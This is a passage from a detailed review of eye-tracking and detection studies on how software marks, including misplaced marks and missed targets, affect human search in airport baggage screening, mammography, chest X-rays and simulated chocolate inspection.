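Drew and colleagues concluded that marks can give people a sense of certainty that leads them to search incompletely. Their evidence for this sense of certainty is indirect, and their evidence for incomplete search is weaker than it appears from the hit rates. In the first experiment, coverage was 42.4% without marks and 40.5% with them, and the difference disappeared when the researchers assumed a larger useful field of view.

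A gap of 1.9 percentage points is also far too small to explain the misses in any simple way. If targets were equally likely to be anywhere, and people missed exactly those outside the covered area, misses would have risen by 1.9 percentage points, but they rose by about 25. The average could hide a larger drop in coverage in the displays where the target had no mark. People may also have covered nearly as much of the display but looked in less useful places, or given each place less attention.

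In the second experiment, observers with marks also looked at less of the display, yet they found unmarked targets about as well as observers without marks did. Looking at less of the display therefore does not necessarily lead to more missed targets.

Then there is the question of what counts as one piece of evidence. The coverage comparison was between different people, and some people simply look around more than others. A statistical test that treats every trial as independent will exaggerate how much the data can show. If n people each complete m trials, and the correlation between trials by the same person is ρ, the trials are worth only about

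$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 24 people, 100 trials each and a correlation of 0.3 (invented numbers, but not extreme), 2,400 trials are worth about 78. Drew and colleagues' tests of the hit rates have 22 degrees of freedom, which reflects the number of observers and not the number of trials, so the cost for unmarked targets is safe from this objection. Their abstract calls the change in coverage reliable without giving a test. For a difference of 1.9 points, only a test that counts people should carry much weight.

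The experiment is good evidence that people miss more unmarked targets when other targets are marked, at least when targets are hard to find. It is also decent evidence that some of those misses happen because people never look at the target, but weak evidence that they inspect much less of the image as a whole.

### The screener experiment without results

In June 2025, CASRA announced that it had run an eye-tracking experiment in which airport security officers inspected images of cabin baggage with and without APIDS. The measures include how long screeners fixate on threats in each condition. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the software's error rate. CASRA promised findings once the analysis is complete, but its publication list from July 2026 includes no paper from the experiment.

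Fixation time on threats is weak evidence by itself, because a screener will naturally look longer at a gun with a coloured box around it. It would be more useful to compare how much of the bag outside the mark screeners look at, and what share of unmarked threats they never fixate. That share would need to be counted separately for silent misses, where the system marks nothing, and miscues, where it marks the wrong place. Until a study reports these figures, the best evidence on trained observers comes from medicine.

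### Trained readers and the pull of a mark

It is easy to see marks draw the eyes in a moving picture. In CT colonography, a computer turns a CT scan of the bowel into a film that moves through the colon, and the reader watches for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. In *The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance*, Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues (2015) showed 15 such films, each with and without marks, to 42 readers, 17 of whom were experienced. Because the polyps moved, the team measured how the eyes followed them instead of counting fixations.

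With marks, readers' eyes began to follow a polyp after a median of 0.48 seconds, down from 0.58, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015). Correct identifications rose from 74% to 87%. Inexperienced readers also followed the marks for longer, and the researchers called the marks a major distractor, especially for them.

Each film contained one polyp, so the researchers could not test whether a mark on one polyp makes people miss another. They left that question for later work, along with whether a false mark distracts readers from a real polyp elsewhere. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnieEurope that the results were a warning to stay vigilant but no reason to give up the software, since readers find more polyps with it overall.

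Marks on still images also draw the eyes, though less consistently. Matsumoto and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lesions. With a correct box, their eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. In a larger study of mammograms, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found that radiologists looked at the lesion longer with the software, but not detectably sooner. They first fixated on the region after 3.4 seconds without the software and 3.8 seconds with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps specialists who have their own order for reading a mammogram keep to it for the first few seconds, even when a mark is on the screen.

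### More coverage in one study, less in another

Of the two studies, Gommers and colleagues' provides the better evidence on coverage. Twelve breast radiologists from ten institutions read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, both with and without commercial software. The software lowered coverage, the share of the breast within 2.5° of a fixation, from 11.1% to 9.5%, a relative drop of about 14%. Time on the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds, and total reading time hardly changed.

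The readers' accuracy, measured as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This area is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Gommers and colleagues describe the new pattern as a more efficient search.

That is a fair description of the average, but the average combines cancers that the software marked with any that it did not. Drew and colleagues' overall figures also improved, even though people missed more than twice as many unmarked targets. The coverage figure can't distinguish an efficient search from a neglectful one, because it doesn't show what the skipped tissue contained.

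In the chest X-ray study, by contrast, the radiologists covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs when correct boxes were on the screen, and took 4.9 seconds longer. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the lesion fast and then verifying it thoroughly. But the reading order could also explain the result. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first, then read the same images without them at least two weeks later. By then they knew the equipment and the task, and may have remembered some of the images. Any of these would make them read faster, which shortens the gaze path and lowers coverage.

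Session order can't easily explain why people looked at the lesions sooner in the first session, though, because unfamiliarity should have slowed them down. It is therefore reasonable to credit the boxes with the faster first look, but whether they also caused the extra coverage remains an open question. These results apply only to lesions with a correct box, because the main gaze analysis left out all the others.

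Marks may also disturb the order in which people look at things, which coverage does not capture. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues had six novice and six expert radiologists read 50 chest X-rays before, with and after AI assistance. They divided each image into a seven-by-seven grid and recorded the sequence of cells each reader visited. To compare two sequences, they counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and adjusted for length. For example, turning the path ABCD into ACDE takes two edits, deleting B and adding E. These distances between sequences are small if a reader works through every image in the same order.

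The novices' sequences became markedly less alike with AI, and stayed that way after the AI was gone. The experts' did not change significantly, but with only six experts, a modest effect could have gone undetected. As in the chest X-ray pilot, the conditions came in a fixed order, so tiredness could also have made the novices' search less regular. A less regular search is also not necessarily worse, because a reader who goes to the marked area first and then inspects everything else would get a larger distance between sequences without missing anything.

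### When the software marks nothing on the threat

The errors that matter most are on unmarked targets, and most of the studies above provide little evidence about them. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, deliberately chose cases in which the software was often wrong. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Six weeks later they read them again with commercial software. In 14 cases the software had missed a cancer, and in another 14 it had marked something harmless.

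For the cancers that the software missed, the specialist readers' median sensitivity (hit rate) fell from 71% to 39%. That is a larger drop than untrained observers showed for letters in noise.

Their gaze changed very little by comparison. They made 0.44 fixations per second on these cases with the software and 0.47 without it. Readers took a median of about 25 seconds over a case with no marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, so the difference comes to less than one fixation per case. People usually make several fixations a second, so the measure must leave many of them out.

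*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the team's interpretation that readers searched less and paused less often when the AI failed to highlight the right area, "leading to undetected lesions". The gaze data don't establish that the reduced search caused the misses. A fraction of a fixation could matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but a rate for the whole case can't show that. The published summaries don't report what share of the missed cancers readers never looked at, so they don't show whether readers failed to search the right area or looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

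There is some reason to suspect that the readers changed how they decided what to report. For the healthy cases that the software had marked, their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. With the software, they therefore reported cancer less often both in cases that had it and in these healthy cases. Greater reluctance to report anything would produce both changes, even if the readers searched exactly as before. Because the unaided reading always came first, this reluctance might have come from the software or partly from seeing the cases a second time.

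A mark can even reassure a reader, as in one example described by AuntMinnie. Six of ten readers reported a false finding on a normal mammogram without the software, and two did when the software had drawn three marks on it. The marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. If the readers could see these scores, they had good reason to take the marks lightly. Most airport software does not display a score by default, so screeners would have to judge from the object itself how seriously to take a mark.

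Matsumoto and colleagues' experiment also contained 24 lesions without a correct box, and their results show how much an average can hide. Twelve of the images had no box at all (silent misses), and the other twelve had a box in the wrong place (miscues). The team had told the radiologists that the software was right 80% of the time for images with and without lesions. The journal article gives no separate hit rates for the miscues, but its percentages for the other groups and for all lesions together are enough to recover them. These are the lesions each radiologist found, out of 12:

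| | Silent misses, no boxes shown in session | Silent misses, boxes in use | Miscues, no boxes shown in session | Miscues, boxes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Radiologist 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Radiologist 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Two of the radiologists did no worse on unmarked lesions when boxes were in use. The third, Radiologist 2, fell from 16 of 24 correct to 2 of 24. Radiologist 2's answers agreed with the boxes on about 95% of all images, including 8 of the 12 healthy images with a false box. On correctly marked lesions, Radiologist 2 took a median of 5.2 seconds, less than half as long as either colleague.

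A study that reported only the average would have found a moderate negative effect on everybody. Three readers are too few to show how common the second radiologist's approach is, but a qualified doctor can work this way even after being told that the software misses one lesion in five.

The gaze data do not clearly show that Radiologist 2 stopped looking around the rest of the image. An appendix in an earlier version by Matsumoto and colleagues gives medians for the silent misses, but its session columns appear to be swapped, because they are the reverse of the main results. If so, Radiologist 2 covered about 62% of the lungs on those images when boxes were in use, compared with 41% in the other session, and still missed ten of the twelve lesions. This is at most a hint, because only eight of the twelve images had usable gaze data from both sessions, but it suggests a problem with the decision,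 or with attention to what was in view, more than a failure to look at part of the image.

### When the mark is in the wrong place

The most direct evidence that a misplaced mark cuts search short comes from a simulated chocolate factory. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) showed people photographs of a mould with 81 chocolate bars and asked whether any bar was faulty. They ran two experiments with 30 participants each, none of them professional inspectors. The second experiment used only one kind of fault, a small fracture that was difficult to detect.

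Before each photograph, participants saw the AI's verdict on the chocolate, "faulty" or "okay", for a second and a half. They then had up to five seconds to answer. In one half of the experiment they got only this verdict, while in the other half a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". Many such systems display a heat map, a coloured haze over the areas that influenced the verdict. The researchers chose boxes because they don't cover the fault, and this makes the display more like an airport scanner's.

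The researchers simulated the AI, so they could decide exactly how it went wrong. It was right on 70% of the images. The other 30% were split equally among silent misses, false alarms and miscues, in which the AI correctly classified the chocolate as faulty but put the box around an intact bar.

| | Experiment 1, verdict only | Experiment 1, with box | Experiment 2, verdict only | Experiment 2, with box |
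|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct box: fault fixated | 85.6% | 98.4% | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Correct box: fault missed | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Miscue: time on the rest of the mould | 1.2 s | 0.7 s | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Miscue: fault fixated | 85.8% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 53.6% |
| Miscue: fault missed | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Silent miss: fault fixated | 83.9% | 83.9% | 68.9% | 68.4% |
| Silent miss: fault missed | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |

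When the box was misplaced, participants spent roughly 40% less time looking at the rest of the mould, looked at the fault less often and missed it more often. Their total time did not fall significantly, because they spent some of it on the empty box. Someone who measured only answers and response times would have seen more errors at about the same speed, but could not have told whether people searched badly or judged badly.

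Treating the hit rate as F × R lets us estimate how many of the lost hits came from not looking at the fault. In the second experiment, miscues lowered F from 0.749 to 0.536 and the hit rate from 70.7% to 45.9%. If people found a fault only by fixating it, R fell from about 0.94 to 0.86, and the drop in F accounts for around three quarters of the lost hits. In the first experiment, R hardly changed, so the drop in F accounts for nearly all the lost hits. These estimates are rough because participants sometimes answered "faulty" without having looked at the fault, which the verdict made more likely.

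This matches the first experiment by Drew and colleagues, and the change in search is much more convincing than their 1.9-point difference in coverage. The AI flagged the chocolate as faulty and marked the supposed fault with a box, but the bar in the box was fine. Many participants seem to have concluded, understandably, that the AI was wrong about the whole mould. On false alarms, judging the whole mould by the boxed bar gave them the right answer in less time.

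Müller and colleagues report, however, that with boxes in use, people missed about as many faults when the box was in the wrong place as when the software missed the fault and gave no warning (54% and 51% in the second experiment). Misplaced boxes look very harmful because they are compared with a correct verdict and no box, which tells people that there is a fault but not where it is. A comparison for airports would more likely be with no software at all, and the harm could then be smaller.

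Silent misses had no detectable effect on gaze. Participants fixated the fault just as often whether or not they were using a system that drew boxes, and the rise in errors could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that people had already found about half of these faults before the missing box could reassure them. Two thirds of the moulds also contained a fault, so participants had good reason to keep searching. At a checkpoint, almost every bag is harmless, so a screener who sees no box has much less reason to do so.

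Participants differed widely here too. Most searched the rest of the mould after looking at a misplaced box, but for very different lengths of time. They did not divide clearly into people who trusted the system and people who checked it.

### From letters, lungs and chocolate to bags

The faster first look should carry over to baggage. It appeared in untrained observers, experienced colonography readers and the three chest radiologists, and a coloured box on a cluttered X-ray image is hard to overlook. The mammography readers were the exception, and they had around half a minute per case. Donnelly and colleagues mention that screeners often have only about six seconds per image, so spending two seconds on a harmless charger would use a third of that time.

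The time limit makes the chocolate experiments more relevant to screening, because five seconds per image is close to a screener's pace. People spent time on the misplaced box that they needed for the other 80 bars. But every mould had the same regular layout, and a fault was easy to recognise once found. A screener also has to work out what each object in a bag is.

Bags therefore seem to lie between Drew and colleagues' two experiments, with some threats hard to find and others hard to identify. In McCarley and colleagues' experiment with knives and no marks, people failed to fixate about a third of the knives even after four sessions of practice, so there is plenty of room for a mark to make the search worse. A misplaced mark should most hinder the search for small weapons in crowded bags, and matter less for a large pistol that people notice wherever they are looking. This is an inference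 from the two experiments with letters, and nobody has tested it with gaze data from screeners.

Coverage percentages, however, do not transfer from breast imaging to baggage screening. When Gommers and colleagues' readers skipped a little more of the breast, they may have known from experience which parts were safe to skip, and screeners have much less of that knowledge.

The radiology studies also don't address a complication of airport software. In a mammogram, the reader and the software look for the same disease, so a missing mark is evidence that the image is healthy. An EDSCB looks for explosives, so a missing mark is evidence about bombs but not about knives, and the screener should search for knives as carefully as before. None of these eye-tracking studies tested whether people can make this distinction. APIDS is closer to the medical case because it marks guns and knives directly,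 although it too covers only the categories its developers have trained it to detect.

Experience offers some protection, but not reliably. Belde and colleagues' experts kept their usual way of looking, and the experienced colonography readers were less distracted than the novices. Yet Taib and colleagues' readers, most of whom had many years of experience, missed far more cancers when the software had missed them first. Hall reports as a limitation of the study that these readers were new to working with the software. Screeners at an airport with APIDS see its marks all day. They might learn which marks to ignore or get used to the software being right, and short experiments can't show which.

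Targets were also far more common in all of these studies than they are at a checkpoint. Half of Gommers and colleagues' cases had cancer, and two thirds of the chest X-rays had a lesion. Drew, Guthrie and Reback later examined the drawbacks of marks when targets are rare in *Worse in Real Life* (2020), but their observers were not airport screeners either.

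## How often do screeners miss threats the software did not mark?

In experiments by researchers in Switzerland, airport screeners found fewer knives when explosives-detection software marked a harmless object in the same bag (a miscue). The drop was about eight percentage points across a whole group of screeners, and probably larger for the bags that had a miscue. When the software failed to mark a bomb (a silent miss), screeners found most of the bombs in one experiment and missed most of them in another. Neither experiment recorded gaze, so any claim about where the screeners looked is inferred from their answers and response times.

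### Knives in bags with a mark elsewhere

The best evidence on miscues comes from *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), which tested 112 professional screeners from one international airport. The analysis excluded six screeners with incomplete data and seven with unusually low detection rates, leaving 99.

Each screener inspected 534 colour images of real passenger bags, shown from two angles. Image experts had digitally inserted a bomb into 64 of the bags, a gun into 32 and a knife into another 32. Screeners had 15 seconds per image and reported a threat by clicking on it. The researchers counted a hit only if the click landed on the real threat. This rule avoids a problem Kierzkowski and colleagues found in their own test, where some operators scored hits while pointing at the wrong object.

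The simulated software was an EDSCB that drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and also produced 32 wrong frames. The researchers divided the screeners at random into three groups, which differed only in where those 32 wrong frames appeared:

| | False-alarm group | Miscue group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless bags with a frame (of 406) | 32 | 0 | 16 |
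| Gun bags with a frame on something else (of 32) | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Knife bags with a frame on something else (of 32) | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Bombs found | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| Typical response time, bomb bags | 3.3 s | 3.4 s | 3.3 s |

An EDSCB does not screen for guns or knives, so every gun and knife in the experiment was an unmarked threat. Bags containing these weapons never had a frame in the false-alarm group, but in the other two groups some had a frame around a harmless item.

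Screeners in the miscue and mixed groups found about eight percentage points fewer knives than those in the false-alarm group. Gun detection was less affected. The miscue group found about as many guns as the false-alarm group, but the mixed group found fewer. Huegli and colleagues had expected a larger effect on knife detection because knives are smaller than guns and vary more in shape, which makes them harder to detect. The small differences in bomb detection could be due to chance.

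Response times did not differ significantly between the groups for any kind of bag. The researchers take this as evidence that screeners didn't miss more knives simply because they answered faster. But response times don't show whether screeners searched the rest of the bag as thoroughly. They may have spent time on the frame instead of the other objects, as people did with misplaced boxes in Müller and colleagues' chocolate experiments. Huegli and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to find out whether miscues stop people from scanning the rest of the bag or from detecting what is there.

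The study also had no group that worked without software. The eight-point difference is between software that sometimes marks the wrong thing in a knife bag and software that never marks anything in one, so it can't be used to work out whether screeners would have found more or fewer knives with no software. An EDSCB could, for instance, make people concentrate on explosives and neglect knives in every bag, and all three groups would show that effect equally.

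Some misses in the experiment would not have let a knife through at an airport. If a screener mistook the framed object for a bomb and clicked on it, the researchers counted the knife as missed, but a real bag would have gone to secondary search. However, screeners recognised most of the miscues as false, so they probably missed most of the extra knives by correctly dismissing the frame and then clearing the bag.

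### What a single miscue costs

The eight points are an average over all 32 knives, and most of those knives had no miscue in the mixed group. If miscues harm detection only in the bags where they occur, then

$$\text{group loss} = \text{share of knife bags with a miscue} \times \text{loss per miscued bag}.$$

The miscue group and the mixed group both lost eight points, although half the knife bags in the miscue group had a miscue and only a quarter in the mixed group did. If a miscue does harm only in its own bag, the loss per miscued bag was 16 points in the miscue group and 32 in the mixed group, and the published average understates the effect of a miscue by a factor of two to four. But if each miscue also did the same amount of harm, the mixed group should have lost half as much as the miscue group. The published results do not separate knives in miscued bags from knives in unmarked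 ones, so any explanation of the equal losses is an inference.

Huegli and colleagues suggest that the miscue group adapted, because in that group a frame around something harmless always meant that the bag contained a gun or a knife. The screeners could have noticed this during the 66 practice images with feedback, and the researchers had told them that miscues could occur. In the mixed group, only half of the wrong frames came with a weapon, so a wrong frame was a much weaker clue. Screeners in the miscue group also accepted wrong frames less often than the others, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the larger figure of 32 points is closer to what would happen at an airport, where a frame around something harmless almost never means a weapon elsewhere in the bag.

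Miscues might also have affected bags without any frame. In all three groups, 454 of the 534 bags had no frame, but the number of those bags that held a gun or knife varied:

| | False-alarm group | Miscue group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and knives in bags without a frame | 64 | 32 | 48 |
| Share of bags without a frame | 14% | 7% | 11% |

An unframed bag was therefore half as likely to contain a weapon in the miscue group as in the false-alarm group. People search less thoroughly when targets are rarer, so the miscue group may have overlooked more knives in the unframed bags too. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the groups spent about the same time on harmless bags.

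Chance is at least as good an explanation. Each group had only about 33 screeners, and no test beforehand checked that the groups were equally skilled. The mixed group also had the lowest hit rate for bombs, even though the software marked the same number of bombs for all three groups, so it may have contained slightly weaker screeners. If a miscue lowers the hit rate by 16 points, the mixed group's rate should have fallen by four points instead of eight, and a four-point discrepancy would not be surprising with groups this small.

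The researchers could narrow this estimate with their existing data by comparing detection of knives in miscued and unmarked bags within each group. For now, 16 to 32 points is only a reasonable guess at how much miscuing a bag reduces detection.

If miscues cause harm only in the bags where they appear, the eight-point average would overstate their effect at an airport, because the experiment contained far more miscues than a checkpoint would. Software with a false-alarm rate of 7% would put a wrong frame in about 70 of every 1,000 bags that contain a knife. If each wrong frame lowered the chance of detecting the knife by 16 to 32 percentage points, screeners would miss an extra 11 to 22 of those 1,000 knives. Applying the eight-point average to all 1,000 bags would give 80.

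The researchers excluded seven screeners for low detection, which could also affect the estimate. Among Matsumoto and colleagues' three radiologists, most of the harm from marks came from one who followed them almost completely. If any of the seven screeners followed the marks as closely, the analysis left out some of the people whom miscues harmed most. But the seven may equally have been poor at the task for other reasons.

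### Why students miss more

Students seem to do much worse than this. In 2005, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan tested students with greyscale images of bags and software that marked suspected knives. According to Huegli and colleagues, the marks helped the students overall, especially when the software was more reliable, but the students missed most of the knives when there was a miscue.

The figures for the students and the screeners measure different things. The students missed most of the knives, while the screeners' miss rate was eight percentage points higher than a comparison group's. To compare the harm, we would need to know how many knives the students miss in the same bags without any marks.

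Students miss a great many. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students on the same greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid. They could set it to frame the suspected item, frame the whole bag, or stay off, and could change the setting at any time. As in the 2025 experiment, participants had to click on the item they were reporting. These are the shares of guns and knives they located correctly:

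| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 74% | 78% |
| Students | 42% | 57% |

The students failed to locate 58% of the weapons when the images had no marks. Goh's students could therefore have missed most of the knives in miscued bags even if the miscues had done no harm. However, Goh's students saw different images and searched only for knives, so 58% is not their baseline miss rate.

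The table also suggests that a wrong mark would harm students more than screeners. The aid raised the students' score by 15 points. The screeners' score rose by only four, which could be due to chance, and three of the 15 screeners who had the aid never turned it on. A student who relies on the mark to find a knife is probably more likely to miss it when the mark is in the wrong place than a screener who can recognise the knife without help. The experiment does not test this directly. The aid produced miscues but never a silent miss, and the published hit rates combine bags with correct and misplaced frames.

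The screeners' higher compliance with the software seems to contradict this, but some of it is probably just better detection. They answered "threat" to 76% of the aid's alarms, and the students to only 58%. Chavaillaz and colleagues counted any "threat" answer as compliance, wherever the participant clicked, so a screener who ignored a misplaced frame and found the real gun elsewhere in the bag would count as having complied. In the 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues counted compliance only if the screener clicked on the framed object.

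What the software is designed to detect also matters. Goh's students were searching for knives with software that detected knives, so if it framed an object that turned out not to be a knife, a student could reasonably conclude that the bag contained no knife. The screeners' software was designed to detect explosives. If it frames a harmless block of cheese, for example, the screener has no reason to rule out a knife elsewhere in the bag.

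If this difference is important, miscues from an APIDS, which looks for guns and knives itself, could hurt screeners' performance more than miscues from an EDSCB. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested screeners with both kinds of software. Such a comparison would be useful to airports that are now adding APIDS to their scanners.

Huegli and colleagues add that colour may have helped their screeners, because it makes prohibited items easier to pick out. Goh's images were greyscale. Huegli's screeners also knew in advance that miscues could occur. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap comes from professional training.

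Goh (2005) also recorded eye movements on marked baggage images for the dissertation *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*. Some participants saw a green circle around the suspected target, and others saw a green border around the whole image, which indicated only that the software had detected a possible target somewhere in the bag. Goh warned that the circle could cause attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on one spot and neglect the rest of the image.

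People who had the circle made better use of the software than those who had the border, and they looked at the target for longer. In a second session without the software, people who had used either aid did better than a control group that had never had an aid. The advantage was greatest after practice with the more reliable circle. Goh suggests that the extra time looking at targets may have helped people learn to recognise them.

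This is encouraging for using marks in training. It is weaker evidence about missed threats, because the time people spend on a target they are looking at doesn't show what happens when the circle is around something else.

### Bombs in bags without a mark

Silent misses are harder to study with the published figures, because researchers usually combine them with something else. In the 2025 experiment, the software overlooked 16 of the 64 bombs and left those bags unframed. Huegli and colleagues report that screeners found most of the 16, but give only the hit rate for all 64 together. That is enough to work out a minimum. If M is the share of marked bombs that screeners found and U the share of unmarked ones, then

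$$\text{overall hit rate} = 0.75\,M + 0.25\,U.$$

U is lowest if screeners found every marked bomb, so that M is 1. The three groups' overall hit rates then give these results, with a second column for the case in which screeners found only 95% of the marked bombs:

| Group | Unmarked bombs found, if M = 100% | Unmarked bombs found, if M = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm group (93% overall) | 72% | 87% |
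| Miscue group (92% overall) | 68% | 83% |
| Mixed group (90% overall) | 60% | 75% |

Screeners found at least 60% to 72% of the bombs that the software missed, and perhaps considerably more. This is better than the 56% of unmarked targets that Drew and colleagues' untrained observers found among letters, though that figure combines silent misses with miscues. The software alone would have found 75% of the bombs, and the screeners and software together found at least 90%, so it is useful for a person to look at images without a mark.

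*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with a much worse result. The researchers tested 100 professional screeners and analysed the results of 98. All the threats were inside electronic devices, half of them notebooks. One group saw the devices in separate trays without software, another saw them in trays with an EDSCB, and a third saw them inside packed bags with an EDSCB. The software marked 75% of the bombs and gave a false alarm on 9% of the images without one.

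Screeners in this experiment missed most of the bombs that the software had not marked. Each screener saw 16 bombs, and the software probably left only about four of them unmarked, so the result is based on few images, though many people saw them.

Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed these bombs because they relied too much on the software. That may be true, but the high miss rate alone does not prove it. When the devices were inside bags, screeners also ignored many correct alarms and missed many bombs in total. These bombs were evidently hard to recognise even with a frame around them, so screeners would probably have missed many of the unmarked ones even without relying on the software. This is difficult to settle because no group searched the packed bags without software. One group did search for devices in trays without it, so the fair comparison there is between the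 two groups' hit rates for the four or so bombs that the software overlooked.

The results of the two experiments are therefore more consistent than they seem. The bombs in the 2025 experiment were of a kind that trained screeners usually detect well, and screeners found most of those the software did not mark. The bombs in the 2022 experiment were much harder to detect, and screeners missed most of the unmarked ones. In the opening example of 100 bombs, the software left 25 unmarked. Screeners would find at least 15 to 18 of those at the 2025 rates, but fewer than 13 at the 2022 rate.

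How much a screener adds depends on which bombs the software misses. The screener is a good safeguard if people recognise those bombs easily, but adds much less than you would expect from the average hit rate if people find them difficult too. Experiments with simulated software can't show which is the case, because researchers decide which bombs it marks.

Experiments with students have not filled the gap. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues gave 120 students an aid for detecting guns and knives. It made false alarms and silent misses, but no miscues. When it detected nothing, it displayed "No target" in green, which is more reassuring than the absence of a frame.

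The study measured reliance, the share of the aid's "No target" messages that students agreed with. Reliance combines correct messages with wrong ones, so it does not show how often students missed a weapon that the aid had also missed. The less reliable version of the aid was wrong on 72 of 256 images, with equal numbers of false alarms and misses. It displayed "No target" 128 times, correctly for 92 harmless bags and wrongly for 36 bags with a weapon. Two students who each agreed with 115 of those messages would have the same reliance, 90%, but could miss very different numbers of weapons. One might clear all 92 harmless bags and miss 23 of the 36 weapons (64%), while the other might raise seven false alarms and miss 30 weapons (83%).

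### Both errors in the same search

Mammograms provide a useful comparison, because Kunar, Watson and colleagues, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, reported silent misses and miscues separately and also ran similar searches without software. Huegli and colleagues describe the participants as radiologists, but they were volunteers, mostly in their early twenties, whom the researchers had taught to recognise the cancers. There were 24 in each experiment. Cancers appeared in only 2% of the images in the conditions below, and these are the shares that people missed:

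| | No software | Correct box | Miscue | Silent miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for one known cancer | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Searching for several kinds of mass | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

When people searched for a single known cancer, silent misses, in which the software drew no box, did the most harm. People had good reason to search an image with a box more carefully, even if the box was in the wrong place, because 6.4% of the images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 0.5% of those without.

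The order reversed when people searched for eight different masses, four cancerous and four benign. They missed more cancers after a miscue than after a silent miss. After a silent miss, they missed slightly fewer cancers than other volunteers did without any software.

These last figures overstate how well volunteers with the software detected masses, because they were much more willing to report one. They reported a mass in 32% of healthy images without a box and 47% of healthy images with one, compared with 13% for volunteers without the software. Nobody had to point to the mass, so a volunteer could correctly report one while looking at the wrong spot.

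A rough correction is possible. Suppose that people who fail to find the cancer still answer "present" as often as they do on a comparable healthy image. If g is that false-alarm rate, the share of cancers they really found is

$$\frac{\text{hit rate} - g}{1 - g}.$$

This gives 77% without software, 76% after a silent miss and 54% after a miscue. On this estimate, silent misses did almost no harm, while a miscue lowered the rate by 23 percentage points, which happens to fall within the 16 to 32 points estimated for screeners looking for knives. For the single known cancer, false alarms were so rare that the correction changes almost nothing. Silent misses are still the more harmful error there.

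Screeners also look for many kinds of threat, so the search for several masses more closely resembles their work. The resemblance is still loose, because a checkpoint could not function if screeners sent a third of the harmless, unmarked bags to secondary search.

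## Why are unmarked threats missed?

Misplaced marks seem to do harm mainly by taking up time that people would otherwise spend searching the rest of the image. When the software marks nothing, people search a little less and probably also need stronger evidence to call something a threat. Both conclusions come mainly from studies of students, radiologists and people doing simulated factory inspections.

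### Five explanations and their traces

A screener may clear a bag containing a knife when the software has framed a phone charger instead or marked nothing. This could happen in at least five ways.

The frame may draw the screener's eyes to the charger first (capture). The screener may spend roughly the same time on every bag, so two seconds on the charger leave two seconds less for the knife (a time budget). They may treat checking the charger as the whole job, and feel finished once they have decided it is harmless (early stopping). They may take the absence of a frame as a sign that the bag is safe, and look only briefly (reassurance). Or they may look straight at the knife but, because the software hasn't marked it, need more evidence than usual before reporting it (a higher bar).

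| Explanation | Gaze pattern it predicts | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Eyes reach the mark first and the threat late, but still reach it if there is time | Miscue |
| Time budget | Total time stays the same however long the mark takes, and the rest of the bag gets less | Miscue |
| Early stopping | Search ends soon after the last look at the mark, even if that look was short | Miscue |
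| Reassurance | Short search of unmarked bags, and eyes often never reach the threat | Silent miss |
| Higher bar | Normal search and a normal look at the threat, then "no threat" | Mostly silent miss |

If screeners need more evidence before they call an unmarked item a threat, R (the chance of recognising a fixated threat) falls, but F (the chance of fixating it) does not change. The other explanations mainly involve a lower F. More than one explanation can apply at once, which makes them harder to test.

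### Searching through a small window

The clearest evidence for reassurance comes from an experiment without an eye tracker. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in greyscale X-ray images of bags. The whole image appeared for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. To see more, people had to use the mouse to move a small rectangle that revealed about 6% of the display at a time. Each area turned grey again when the rectangle moved away. One group had five seconds per image and the other ten.

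People could see nothing outside the rectangle, so the area it passed over is the area they could have inspected. This measures search without assuming anything about the useful field of view.

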